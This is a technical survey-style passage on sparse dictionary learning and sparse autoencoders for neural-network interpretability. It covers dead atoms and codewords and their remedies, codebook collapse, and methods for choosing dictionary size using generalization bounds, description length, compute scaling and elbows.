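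Lloyd's algorithm cannot move a codeword whose cell is empty, because an empty cell has no mean. *On time series clustering with k-means* (2024) notes that such a codeword does not change and will probably stay idle. *Further heuristics for k-means* (2014) states that a single round can empty a number of cells proportional to N.

The usual remedies apply the proof directly. One can move an idle codeword to a random data point, or to the point where it lowers the error most, as the library scikit-learn does. One can also split a cell that has a large error. k-means++ tries to prevent the problem by choosing the starting codewords one at a time from the data. It picks each point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest codeword already chosen, so the codewords start far apart. A single run can still end in a local optimum, as in an example from *Local Search k-means++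 with Foresight* (2024).

### Codebooks inside neural networks

A vector-quantized autoencoder places a codebook between two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image or sound into vectors, the codebook replaces each vector with its nearest codeword, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the codewords. All three parts train together. A codeword that is never nearest to any vector has no effect on the output, so it receives no gradient.

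In *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, VQGAN, on 20,000 images. The table gives the average absolute error of the rebuilt images. "Reseeding" also includes a k-means start, and "warm-up" adds 40,000 steps of training without the codebook before the reseeding method begins.

| Codewords (N) | In use, plain training | Error, plain training | Error, reseeding | Error, warm-up |
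|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 82.7% (about 850) | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.143 |
| 16,384 | 8.0% (about 1,300) | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| 65,536 | 2.2% (about 1,400) | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.126 |

Under plain training, making the codebook 64 times as large less than doubled the number of codewords in use and did not change the error. Reseeding brought nearly all of the 16,384 codewords into use but lowered the error only slightly.

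The larger problem was that the encoder's vectors, and the codewords with them, occupied very few dimensions. Zhao and colleagues measured effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The codebook's effective dimension was 2 under plain training and 3 to 5 with reseeding alone. The warm-up raised it to between 17 and 19, and the error then fell as N increased throughout the range.

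Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified linear model. An autoencoder learns the directions of its data in order of variance. A good codebook with log₂ N bits ignores directions whose variance is too small to justify the bits, and early in training these include directions that the encoder has only begun to learn. The decoder then receives no information about them, so the encoder stops learning them. Their variance remains as error that adding codewords cannot remove. In one simulation with 64 directions, where the variance of the j-th direction was proportional to 1/j, training with a 10-bit codebook ended with an effective dimension of 3. The best 10-bit code would use 16 of the directions, according to the standard formula for Gaussian data.

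A codebook can be fully used and still collapse into a few dimensions. The audio model WavTokenizer used all of its codewords when it had 4,096, but in only four effective dimensions. With 16,384 codewords and no warm-up, it used 8.4% of them, or about 1,380, fewer than with the smaller codebook.

An SAE cannot collapse in this way, because the activations it trains on are fixed. Its atoms can still stop activating.

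### When a spare atom is useful

The argument against idle codewords also applies to sparse dictionaries with the best possible codes. Suppose one atom is dead and some input x has nonzero error. If we point the dead atom along x, it reproduces x exactly with coefficient ‖x‖, and all other inputs can keep their old codes. In a continuous distribution, inputs close enough to x also have lower error. Therefore, for any k, an optimal dictionary has no dead atoms unless its error is zero.

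A codebook of N vectors can reach zero error only if the data have at most N distinct points, but a dictionary can reach it on a continuous manifold. For example, if two atoms can be active at once, four atoms are enough to reproduce every point on the unit circle, so adding a fifth cannot reduce the error.

A sparsity penalty can make a spare atom useless even when the error is not zero. Suppose a feature occurs alone as a fixed vector of length v, and the loss includes a penalty of λ for each active atom. The feature adds v² to the loss if no atom represents it and λ if one does. When v² is less than λ, the best dictionary has no atom for the feature. With an L1 penalty, an atom for the feature reduces the loss only if v is greater than λ/2.

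The argument also assumes that x can use the new atom without affecting other inputs, which a one-pass encoder may not allow. For example, a ReLU or JumpReLU atom activates on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate an input in the interior of the data. This may be why Michaud and colleagues found that atoms beyond about two per dimension did not reduce the loss on manifolds with varying lengths.

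### Dead atoms in large SAEs

In 2024, the largest SAEs could have mostly dead atoms. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and counted an atom as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of atoms were dead in the dictionary with 1 million atoms, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary had eight times as many atoms as the middle one but only 4.3 times as many live ones.

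Some of these atoms might be rare rather than dead, but probably only a few. With about 300 atoms active per token, an atom in the largest dictionary would be active about 90 times in 10 million tokens if all atoms were used equally. Even if use fell in proportion to 1/i, where i is the atom's rank, the rarest atom would still be active about five times. Only a much more uneven distribution could make 65% of the atoms look dead by chance.

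Gao and colleagues applied the same definition and reduced the share to 7% in their 16-million-atom dictionary for GPT-4. They used two measures:

- They set each atom's initial encoder weights equal to the atom itself, so that it responds most to its own direction.
- They added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which takes the dead atoms with the largest encoder outputs and trains them to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

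An older method, resampling, periodically restarts dead atoms in directions where the reconstruction error is high. It is the SAE version of reseeding a codeword.

The share of dead atoms still depends heavily on the data and the settings. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 atoms on Gemini text embeddings. Without an auxiliary loss, 29% of the atoms were dead at k = 64, 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. The auxiliary loss reduced the average number of dead atoms from 2,713 to 38 at k = 64, and from 1,296 to 184 at k = 128.

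Differences between models can be much larger. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used identical settings on many models. Almost no atoms were dead for GPT-2, while 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

### Atoms that are dead before training starts

Simon and colleagues traced most of this difference to the mean of the activations. Before training, the encoder computes an atom's value as w · x, where w is a random vector of weights. If μ is the mean activation, this is

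w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The first term is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, the atom's value never rises above zero, and if it is large and positive, the atom is active on every input.

The share of atoms that start out dead depends on γ, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a sample of 100,000 inputs, the predicted share of atoms that never rise above zero is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.001% for γ = 1 and 30% for γ = 8, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. More atoms are dead in a TopK encoder, because an atom must also be among the k largest on some input. With 8,192 atoms, k = 64 and γ = 8, the paper's formula predicts that 97% start out dead. Across 454 model-layer combinations, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of atoms always below zero and 0.89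 with the share that never reached the top k.

Training can revive both groups, but at very different speeds. In experiments on artificial data with γ = 20, atoms with positive values that were never in the top k began to activate within about 200,000 steps, as the values of the live atoms shrank. An atom whose value is always negative gets no gradient and can recover only if the SAE's offset moves towards the mean, which happens slowly when the mean is large. For γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the atoms were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK does not directly help atoms whose values are always negative, because it also sets negative values to zero before computing its reconstruction.

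A simple remedy is to start the offset at the center of the data. In a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of the atoms were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centering. This is good evidence that the dead atoms were a failure of optimization, because a different starting point was enough to put them to use with the same data and dictionary size. A centered SAE with 2,048 atoms also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 atoms captured 73. Simon and colleagues also trained SAEs with no dead atoms on every language model they tried.

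Centering the data is not enough to prevent dead atoms when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and about 58% of the atoms were still dead after training with centering. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction removed the dead atoms at the start of training.

The outputs of attention layers in language models have a milder form of this problem. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that the effective rank of these outputs, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread, was about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations with a lower effective rank had more dead atoms. The researchers initialized the atoms in the space spanned by the highest-variance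 directions and trained them with an optimizer called SparseAdam. Common optimizers keep moving a weight by an average of its past gradients even when its current gradient is zero, but SparseAdam does not update those weights. Together, these changes reduced the share of dead atoms from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of 1 million atoms. Wang and colleagues caution that they have not established how low rank causes atoms to die.

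They also found that a low share of dead atoms does not ensure a low reconstruction error. In their largest dictionaries, AuxK left fewer dead atoms than the new starting directions alone did, but its error was higher. Many of the atoms that AuxK revived seem to have contributed little.

### Spurious minima

The shape of the loss can also keep an atom stuck. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. The SAE has two atoms and k = 1. The first atom has decoder vector (½, ½) and is active on both features with coefficient 1. The second atom is dead, with all its weights at zero. The squared error is ½ on each feature, for a total of 1, while the best SAE has an error of zero.

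Changing only the decoder cannot reduce this error, because the vector (½, ½) is already the mean of the two features and the dead atom's decoder vector has no effect. Changing only the encoder doesn't help either, because the dead atom would add nothing if it became active. Tang and colleagues call such a point a partial minimum. It closely resembles the state in Lloyd's algorithm where one codeword sits at the mean of two groups and another is idle, with no points assigned to it. An error of 1 is the lowest possible with one live atom, so the SAE can improve only if the dead atom's encoder and decoder weights both change.

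Tang and colleagues prove that partial minima in which one atom responds to several features are common, assuming features are so sparse that they almost always occur alone. The proof does not show how often training ends at such a minimum. As a test, they trained SAEs with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3.1 8B and found that resampling the dead atoms after 5,000 of 30,000 steps lowered the final loss. This fits their account, but the argument for moving an idle codeword applies however it became idle, so resampling should help whatever caused the atoms to die.

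Artificial data give some further support. In *SynthSAEBench*, two kinds of SAE had many dead atoms when only 15 atoms were active per input, even with an auxiliary loss. The dead atoms still fired occasionally, but far below the rate needed to count as live. The paper suggests that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima.

### How often each atom should be active

Classical theory also predicts that codewords should be used about equally often when the data lie on a single smooth manifold of high dimension d. This is because a cell's probability is proportional to p^(2/(d+2)), where p is the density of the data near its codeword.

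SAE atoms differ widely in how often they are active. In the two Gemma Scope SAEs with fitted frequency slopes of 0.57 and 0.74, the 100th most common atom is active 14 and 30 times as often as the 10,000th, respectively. If these atoms were codewords on one 20-dimensional manifold, the data density would have to vary by a factor of more than 10^12 to produce the 14-fold difference and about 10^16 to produce the 30-fold difference. On a one-dimensional curve, factors of about 50 and 160 would be enough.

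The measured frequencies therefore make it unlikely that the dictionary tiles one smooth manifold with about 20 dimensions. They fit better with a collection of separate features, some much more common than others, each with one atom or a few. But the prediction of equal use applies to optimal codebooks with one active codeword per input. When several atoms are active, a single elongated cloud of data could also produce uneven use, because atoms along its longest directions would be active on a large share of the inputs. Poor training can also make use uneven, as in the uncentered SAEs where some atoms were active on every input and others on none.

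### Four kinds of waste

A dictionary can also waste atoms that are active. The table separates four cases, of which a count of dead atoms detects only one.

| Kind of waste | When the atom is active | Effect of deleting one atom | Equivalent in a codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead atom | Never, or almost never | None | Empty cell |
| Exact duplicate | On the same inputs as its twin, or a share of them | None, if the twin takes over its coefficient | Repeated codeword |
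| Fine tiling | On its own small region of a manifold | Small increase in error | Ordinary codeword |
| Redundant atoms active together | Alongside others that cover the same directions | Little, if the other coefficients adjust | None |

An optimal codebook has no duplicates, for the same reason that it has no empty cells. Whether an SAE has duplicate atoms depends on how it enforces sparsity. An L1 penalty does not discourage them, but in a TopK SAE, two duplicates that are active together take up two of the k places, and an atom in a different direction could use one of those places to reduce the error.

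Fine tiling keeps reconstruction error low, and an optimal codebook covers a manifold this way. It is wasteful only if the goal is one atom per concept. The same is true of atoms for combinations of features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how an SAE can use one atom for "red triangle" instead of separate atoms for "red" and "triangle", which reduces the number of active atoms from two to one. Covering ten colours and ten shapes takes 20 separate atoms or 100 combined ones. The paper also cites evidence that many SAE atoms are approximately sparse sums of a smaller set of more basic directions, as one would expect if combinations were common.

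A codebook uses one codeword per input, so it has no equivalent of redundant atoms that are active together. Such atoms are typical of dilution, where k is larger than necessary for the data. Reseeding and centering do not address this redundancy, because all the atoms involved are live. A smaller k would reduce it, but if k is too small to span a manifold, the SAE has to tile the manifold instead.

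## Choosing the dictionary size

With unlimited data and the best possible codes, the reconstruction error at a fixed k never rises as the dictionary grows, because a code need not use the added atoms. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore sets no upper limit on N. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that the variance explained by dictionaries for the vision model DINOv3 kept rising with dictionary size and with the number of active units. They therefore concluded that reconstruction alone could not rank dictionaries.

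Sparsity does not help choose the dictionary size either, because a larger dictionary can usually reach the same error with fewer active atoms. The sparsest dictionary has one atom for every possible input, so each input activates only one atom.

Any rule for choosing N therefore needs a penalty on the number of atoms. Researchers often try a few sizes and stop when the results get worse in some other way. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of medical image models, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation. It chose 16, partly because the widest dictionary had many more dead atoms. Dead atoms usually result from failed optimization, so better training might have changed the choice. A more explicit penalty can be based on the training data, bits or computation that the dictionary needs.

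### Training data

A codebook fitted to T samples can do worse on new inputs as N grows. Canas and colleagues give an extreme example with two training points drawn at random from a unit sphere in about 100 dimensions. Random points on such a sphere are almost at right angles to each other. A single codeword at the mean of the two training points has an expected squared error of about 1.5 on a new point. Two codewords, one on each training point, have zero training error but an expected squared error of about 2 on a new point.

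The usual way to bound this effect starts from Δ, the largest difference between training error and true error over all codebooks of size N:

1. The true error of the learned codebook is at most its training error plus Δ.
2. Its training error is no higher than that of the best possible codebook, because k-means (if it finds the optimum) minimizes training error.
3. The training error of the best codebook is at most its true error plus Δ.

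The learned codebook's true error therefore exceeds the best possible error by at most 2Δ. As N grows, the best possible error falls as N^(−2/d), but the bounds on Δ increase. Canas and colleagues discuss two such bounds. One is of order √(Nd/T), ignoring logarithms, for data in d-dimensional space. The other is of order N/√T and does not depend on the dimension of the space.

If we ignore constants, the statistical term equals N^(−2/d) at a dictionary size of N = T^(d/(d+4)) for the Euclidean bound and N = T^(d/(2(d+2))) for the dimension-free bound. With T = 10⁹ samples and d = 20, these sizes are about 3 × 10⁷ and 10⁴ codewords.

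Constants widen this gap further. Keeping the factor d in the Euclidean bound reduces 3 × 10⁷ to 2.6 × 10⁶. The theorem that Canas and colleagues derive from the dimension-free bound includes all its constants. For data spread evenly over a 20-dimensional unit sphere, it gives only about 400 codewords for a billion samples. The bounds show how N might grow with T, but they cannot be used to choose a value for N.

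The trade-off may even be an artefact of the bounds, since Canas and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the available bounds on Δ are tight. For evenly spread data on a smooth surface with d = 20, random codewords have an error within 5% of the best possible when N is large, while halving the size of an optimal codebook raises its error by 7%. A codebook that stores all T samples would therefore beat every codebook half its size. In their simulations with a 19-dimensional sphere, the error on new points fell and then rose as N increased when the training set was small. With larger training sets, it fell throughout the tested range. Images of handwritten digits gave similar results.

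Noise produces a real trade-off. Take the noisy unit circle used earlier, with its noise variance of 0.01 spread over many perpendicular directions. A codeword that averages T/N samples keeps a noise variance of 0.01 · N/T, so the error on new inputs is about

3.29/N² + 0.01 (1 + N/T).

For T = 1,000, this reaches its minimum of 0.0113 at N = 87. Using all 1,000 samples as codewords raises it to about 0.02, because both the codeword and the new input then carry full noise. In d dimensions, balancing N/T against N^(−2/d) in the same way gives N of order T^(d/(d+2)), or about 1.5 × 10⁸ for a billion samples and d = 20.

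### Generalization bounds for sparse dictionaries

Similar bounds exist for dictionaries whose atoms add up. Liu, Tao and Xu (2016), in *Dimensionality-Dependent Generalization Bounds for k-Dimensional Coding Schemes*, cover k-means, sparse coding and several other methods with one theorem. (The "k" in the title is the number of columns, here N.) The difference between training error and true error is at most of order

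√(mN ln(mNT) / T).

The product mN is the number of values in the dictionary, so the bound requires substantially more samples than learned parameters. Earlier dimension-free bounds grow faster with N, and Liu and colleagues' bound is much tighter when N exceeds m, as it does in most SAEs.

The bound is still too loose to choose N for an SAE. With m = 2,304, N = 16,384, a billion samples, and inputs and atoms of length 1, the theorem limits the difference to about 0.9, but the squared error cannot exceed 1 anyway. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.05 would take more than 300 billion samples. Liu and colleagues also prove a version that shrinks almost as fast as 1/T when the training error is close to zero, but it only helps once T is much larger than mN.

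The number of active atoms hardly affects these bounds. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (Vainsencher, 2010) derives a bound of order √(mN log(Tk)/T) for codes with at most k atoms, assuming the atoms are nearly orthogonal. Since k appears only inside the logarithm, the amount of data needed depends mainly on the size of the dictionary. All of these results assume independent samples, but neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent. The results also bound the error of the best code for each input, whereas an SAE computes its code with an encoder that adds parameters of its own.

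### How much data SAEs need in practice

In experiments, SAEs need much less data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) separates the number of different activations an SAE sees from the total number of training examples, counting repeats. The 96 SAEs, trained on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with an average of 32 active atoms, covered four dictionary sizes, three training lengths and eight amounts of unique data, from no repetition to 128 passes over the same activations.

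The variance explained on new text rose quickly with the number of unique activations, then levelled off. For SAEs trained on 1.28 billion examples, the table gives the smallest number tested that came within 0.005 of the best result.

| Atoms (N) | Unique activations needed | Best share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 0.703 |
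| 128,000 | 160 million | 0.720 |

This is about 1,200 unique activations per atom. Since 32 atoms are active on each input, each atom is active on about 39,000 inputs on average. The thresholds are rough because the tested amounts were a factor of two apart. At 32,000 atoms, the threshold was the same for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and for Python code, but twice as high for mathematical text.

Repeating the data cannot make up for a feature that is missing from it. If tokens are independent, a feature that occurs on average once in ten million tokens has a 14% chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million. With a frequency exponent of τ, the number of features that appear often enough to learn grows as T^(1/(1+τ)). The linear relation in the table would then suggest a τ near 0, but only weakly, because variance explained can level off long before an SAE has learned the rarest features.

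Koriagin and colleagues summarize their runs with the formula

variance explained = 0.760 − 0.328 N^(−0.486) − 0.440 E^(−0.477),

where E is an effective number of activations that counts repeats at a discount. The constants match the measurements when N is in thousands and E in millions. If every activation is new, nothing in the formula makes a larger dictionary worse. But repeats lose their value sooner in larger dictionaries, after roughly 24 passes for 16,000 atoms and 8 passes for 128,000.

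With a fixed set of activations and unlimited repetition, the formula therefore has a best N, which is about 40,000 atoms for a million unique activations. The measurements only just agree with this. After 128 passes over a million activations, the variance explained was 0.580 with 16,000 atoms, 0.587 with 32,000 and 0.586 with 64,000. Each value comes from a single run, so the small drop from 32,000 to 64,000 atoms could be chance. For ten million unique activations, the best N would be about 200,000, which is larger than any size Koriagin and colleagues tested.

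### Description length

A second way to penalize extra atoms is to count the bits needed to send the data. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then a code for each input. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model is the one with the lowest total. In *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2010) used MDL to remove the free parameters from dictionary learning and tested the result on image denoising and classification.

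Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed it for SAEs. Their MDL-SAE is the one with the shortest description among all those that meet a chosen limit on the error. If each coefficient takes B bits, the code for one input takes at most about

k (B + log₂ N)

bits. (Leaving out the order of the atoms would save some of these.) For an SAE on GPT-2 small with k = 65, N = 25,000 and B = 7, this is 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

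Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but they multiply the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives 2,006 bits. A more efficient code would identify only the tokens up to the current position, since later tokens do not affect the activation, and would need about 1,000 bits on average. This is fewer bits than the SAE needs, and there is no reconstruction error.

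The formula fails to rule out this absurd dictionary because it doesn't count the bits needed to send the atoms. A forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* explicitly assumes a dataset so large that the dictionary adds a negligible number of bits per input. This is reasonable for 25,000 atoms, but not for 50,257^128.

The method did select an intermediate size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with the same error on test images, using about 5 bits per coefficient. Narrow dictionaries had small, point-like atoms and needed many of them per image, so most of the bits went to coefficients. In very wide dictionaries, the atoms resembled whole digits, and identifying them took many bits. The dictionary with the shortest description had atoms that looked like pen strokes, which many digits could share. The widest SAEs also needed early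 stopping to avoid overfitting, so a shortage of training data probably contributed to this result.

### Fewer active atoms can take more bits

Minimizing bits and minimizing active atoms can favor different dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues give an example with two on–off features, A and B. One dictionary has an atom for each feature. Another has three atoms, for "A only", "B only" and "both", so at most one is ever active. The second dictionary always has fewer active atoms on average.

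Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, adding a third atom for their combination reduces the average number of active atoms from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the code from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input. If they are present together on 8% of inputs, the third atom shortens the code from 0.938 to 0.685 bits. Maximising sparsity therefore always favours adding the combined atom, but minimising description length favours it only when the features occur together often enough.

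Nested features show the opposite effect. All birds are animals, so a code can first send whether "animal" is present, and send whether "bird" is present only when "animal" is. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this takes fewer bits than using separate atoms for "bird" and "other animal", even though more atoms are active.

### Two dictionary sizes compared

The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 lets us compare description lengths at equal error. A dictionary of 131,072 atoms with k = 32 has an error of 0.419, and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms needs k of about 153 to match it. With 7 bits per coefficient, the smaller dictionary takes 153 × (7 + 14) = 3,213 bits per input, and the larger one takes 32 × (7 + 17) = 768.

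The width of GPT-4's activations is not public. If we assume m = 4,096, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and 16 bits for each number in the dictionary, the extra atoms take 7.5 billion bits to send. The larger dictionary saves 2,445 bits per input, so it gives a shorter total description for datasets of more than about 3 million inputs.

The next table extends the calculation to larger dictionaries, with the bits needed to describe the atoms spread over a billion inputs. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the law comes from SAEs with k between 32 and 512.

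| Atoms (N) | k for an error of 0.419 | Code (bits per input) | Dictionary (bits per input) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 153 | 3,213 | 1 | 3,214 |
| 131,072 | 32 | 768 | 9 | 777 |
| 1,048,576 | 14 | 378 | 69 | 447 |
| 4,194,304 | 9.5 | 276 | 275 | 551 |

Of these sizes, about a million atoms gives the shortest description. With ten million inputs instead of a billion, the best size would be about 65,000. This minimum exists because the description includes the bits needed to specify the atoms. If those bits were not counted, the penalty for a wider dictionary would be very weak, and a change that halves k would save bits unless it required more than 128N² atoms, which is 34 billion for N = 16,384.

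Later work by Fel and colleagues includes the missing terms. They add up the bits needed to encode which units are active, their coefficients, the remaining error, and the dictionary itself, with the dictionary's bits divided by the number of tokens. They used this total to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose atoms come in blocks, so that one index activates a whole block. At every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, the block dictionaries needed fewer bits, and the best blocks had between two and four dimensions. Description length can therefore guide the choice of dictionary type as well as size. The best block dimension fell slightly as the dictionary grew, so block dimension and dictionary size are not independent choices.

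Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that training many SAEs and then comparing them takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to penalize the use of atoms during training. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds each atom's largest coefficient over the whole dataset to the loss, so every atom that any input uses adds to the loss. In tests on small images in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), a penalty of this kind gave a lower error with fewer atoms than an L1 penalty. The user still has to choose how heavily to penalize each atom.

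### Computation

The tokens needed for convergence grow as N^0.65 for GPT-4 dictionaries, and Gao and colleagues found a similar exponent of 0.6 for GPT-2 small. The encoder compares every token with all N atoms, so the computation per token is roughly proportional to N. Total training compute C is then proportional to N^1.65, which gives

N ∝ C^0.61.

One should therefore train about four times as many atoms on 2.5 times as many tokens when compute increases tenfold. Gao and colleagues point out that this pattern cannot continue forever, because the number of tokens per atom would approach zero. If the number of tokens eventually has to grow in proportion to N, as the number of unique activations did for Koriagin and colleagues, N can grow only as the square root of C, and ten times the compute would allow only about three times as many atoms.

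One could instead choose the N that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute, without training to convergence. In Gao and colleagues' fit for this case, the error above the floor of 0.09 is proportional to C^(−0.084), so ten times the compute reduces it by 18%. But they call this rule "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. A wider dictionary can reach a lower error just because its code carries more information, and people train SAEs to obtain the atoms, not the reconstructions. They suggest training for a length between those the two rules give.

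Compute rules give the largest dictionary one can train properly with the available compute, regardless of whether the activations contain that many features.

### Looking for an elbow

Shi and colleagues stress that the researcher chooses the dictionary size N, while the number of features in the network is unknown. If the activations are sums of a fixed number M of discrete features, the curve of error against N should have an elbow at N = M, but it should have no elbow if the atoms tile a manifold.

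The elbow may be hard to find even if it exists. It is sharp when all M features are equally common. But if M is one million and the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−1.5), the error with N atoms is proportional to N^(−0.5) − M^(−0.5). Between 1,000 and 2,000 atoms, the slope of this error on a log–log plot is −0.52, almost the same as the −0.5 for infinitely many features. Only a dictionary with several hundred thousand atoms would show that the number of features is finite.

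An elbow also does not prove that the features are discrete. Subspace capture can produce one, once the dictionary has enough atoms to span every manifold, and so can too little data or training. Discrete features may show no elbow if k is smaller than the number of features present at once, because adding atoms for combinations of features keeps lowering the error.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested a related idea on a small network with 64 hidden neurons. The network had learned three parity tasks, each of which required determining whether the number of 1s among four bits was odd or even, so the number of meaningful features was limited. The SAEs had between 32 and 1,024 atoms.

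*Superposition as Lossy Compression* measures an effective number of features instead of the error. This number is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and pᵢ is atom i's share of the total activation over all inputs. Ten equally used atoms count as ten features, and rarely used atoms count for less. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 atoms were active at least once, but the effective number was 5,600. Splitting every atom into two equally used halves doubles the effective number, so the measure is sensitive to tiling and duplication.

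With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, the effective number levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept rising across all sizes tested, which the paper attributes to the SAE splitting single features into arbitrary parts. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

The result supports the prediction for discrete features, but only with a suitable penalty. A plateau may therefore depend on the penalty as well as on the network. According to the paper, absolute counts change with the design of the SAE, so networks should be compared only under identical settings. The test also did not include a curved manifold. On a circle, finer tiling lowers an L1 penalty, so a stronger penalty might not stop the count from growing.

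Description length can also have an elbow. In earlier synthetic experiments by Bricken and colleagues, an entropy measure "bounced" at the correct number of features. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite this result and interpret the minimum in description length on MNIST the same way.

Researchers have found no such elbow in language models across the dictionary sizes they have trained to convergence. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, the three doublings from 16,000 to 128,000 atoms removed 8%, 7% and 6% of the remaining error. A long list of rare features, a tiled manifold or a gradual approach to an error floor could each explain this slow decline.

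### A procedure for choosing N

These results suggest the following procedure, in which each step depends on an assumption that may fail:

1. Set a limit on the error from the intended use. Fel and colleagues added rounding errors to DINOv3 activations and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected with 80% of the variance intact, but depth estimation needed 90%. This step assumes that an SAE's errors do about as much harm as rounding errors of the same size.
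2. Count the unique activations available and divide by about 1,200 to get an upper limit on N. A billion activations would allow about 800,000 atoms, which lies between the two sizes from the k-means bounds. The ratio comes from one layer of one model with k = 32, and allows a small loss of accuracy. Rare features may need far more data.
3. Use short pilot runs to measure how the number of tokens to convergence grows with N, and lower the limit if the compute budget requires it. This assumes that the trend in the pilot runs continues at larger sizes.
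4. Train at least four sizes below the limit, each with several values of k, and centre the data to avoid dead atoms. Measure the error on separate documents. For k-means, Canas and colleagues show that choosing N by the error on held-out data does almost as well as knowing the intrinsic dimension in advance. That guarantee does not cover SAEs, and tokens from the same document would make the test too easy.
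5. For each size, find the smallest k that meets the error limit. Add up the bits for the code and the dictionary, and choose the size with the lowest total. This assumes that a shorter description is easier to interpret, and the answer depends on the number of inputs that share the cost of the dictionary.
6. Check for an elbow in the error and in the effective number of features, using at least two penalty strengths or values of k. An elbow that stays at the same N is some evidence for a natural size, provided all the dictionaries had enough data and training. If there is none, treat N as the resolution of the analysis and repeat any important finding at a second size.

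## What squared error leaves out

A limit on reconstruction error is useful only if errors of the same size do about the same harm. Squared error counts every direction of an activation equally, but the rest of the network may respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others. Classical theory can account for this by weighting the error by direction. It has no similar correction for whether the codewords or dictionary elements are meaningful, because very different codebooks and dictionaries can have the same error.

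### Weighting errors by their effect

Suppose a language model gives one next token a probability of π and another a probability of 1 − π. These probabilities depend on the difference between the two tokens' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If an error in the activation changes this difference by a small amount δ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and changed predictions is about ½π(1 − π)δ². KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The same change in the logit difference therefore produces about 25 times as much divergence when π is 0.5 as when it is 0.99.

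A weighted distortion takes such differences into account. If c is the codeword for x, the distortion is

(x − c)ᵀ M(x) (x − c),

where the matrix M(x) gives the sensitivity to errors in each direction at x. Linder, Zamir and Zeger (1999), in *High-Resolution Source Coding for Non-Difference Distortion Measures*, treat smooth distortion measures that are zero only when c = x. For c close to x, these have approximately the form above, and M(x) is half the matrix of second derivatives. Examples include measures of speech distortion and of perceived image quality. Li, Chaddha and Gray (1999), in *Asymptotic performance of vector quantizers with a perceptual distortion measure*, extended Gersho's bounds on the error of large codebooks to weighted distortions.

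We can derive the best density of codewords, λ(x), from the unweighted case. Near any point, stretching the space by the square root of M(x) turns the weighted error into ordinary squared error. The stretch multiplies volumes by √det M(x), so a cell of volume 1/(Nλ) has a mean weighted error of J_d det M(x)^(1/d) (Nλ)^(−2/d). Averaging over the data gives

D ≈ J_d N^(−2/d) ∫ p(x) det M(x)^(1/d) λ(x)^(−2/d) dx.

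This is the earlier formula with p(x) replaced by p(x) det M(x)^(1/d), and so

λ(x) ∝ p(x)^(d/(d+2)) · det M(x)^(1/(d+2)).

Making a region 100 times as sensitive in every direction raises its codeword density as much as putting 100 times as much data in it. The density increases by a factor of 4.6 when d = 1 and 66 when d = 20. If only one of the 20 directions is 100 times as sensitive, the density increases by 23%, but the cells are a tenth as wide in that direction as in the others.

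The exponent is still 2/d if errors in every direction affect the output. If the output depends on only r fixed directions, a codebook needs to cover only those, and the exponent rises to 2/r.

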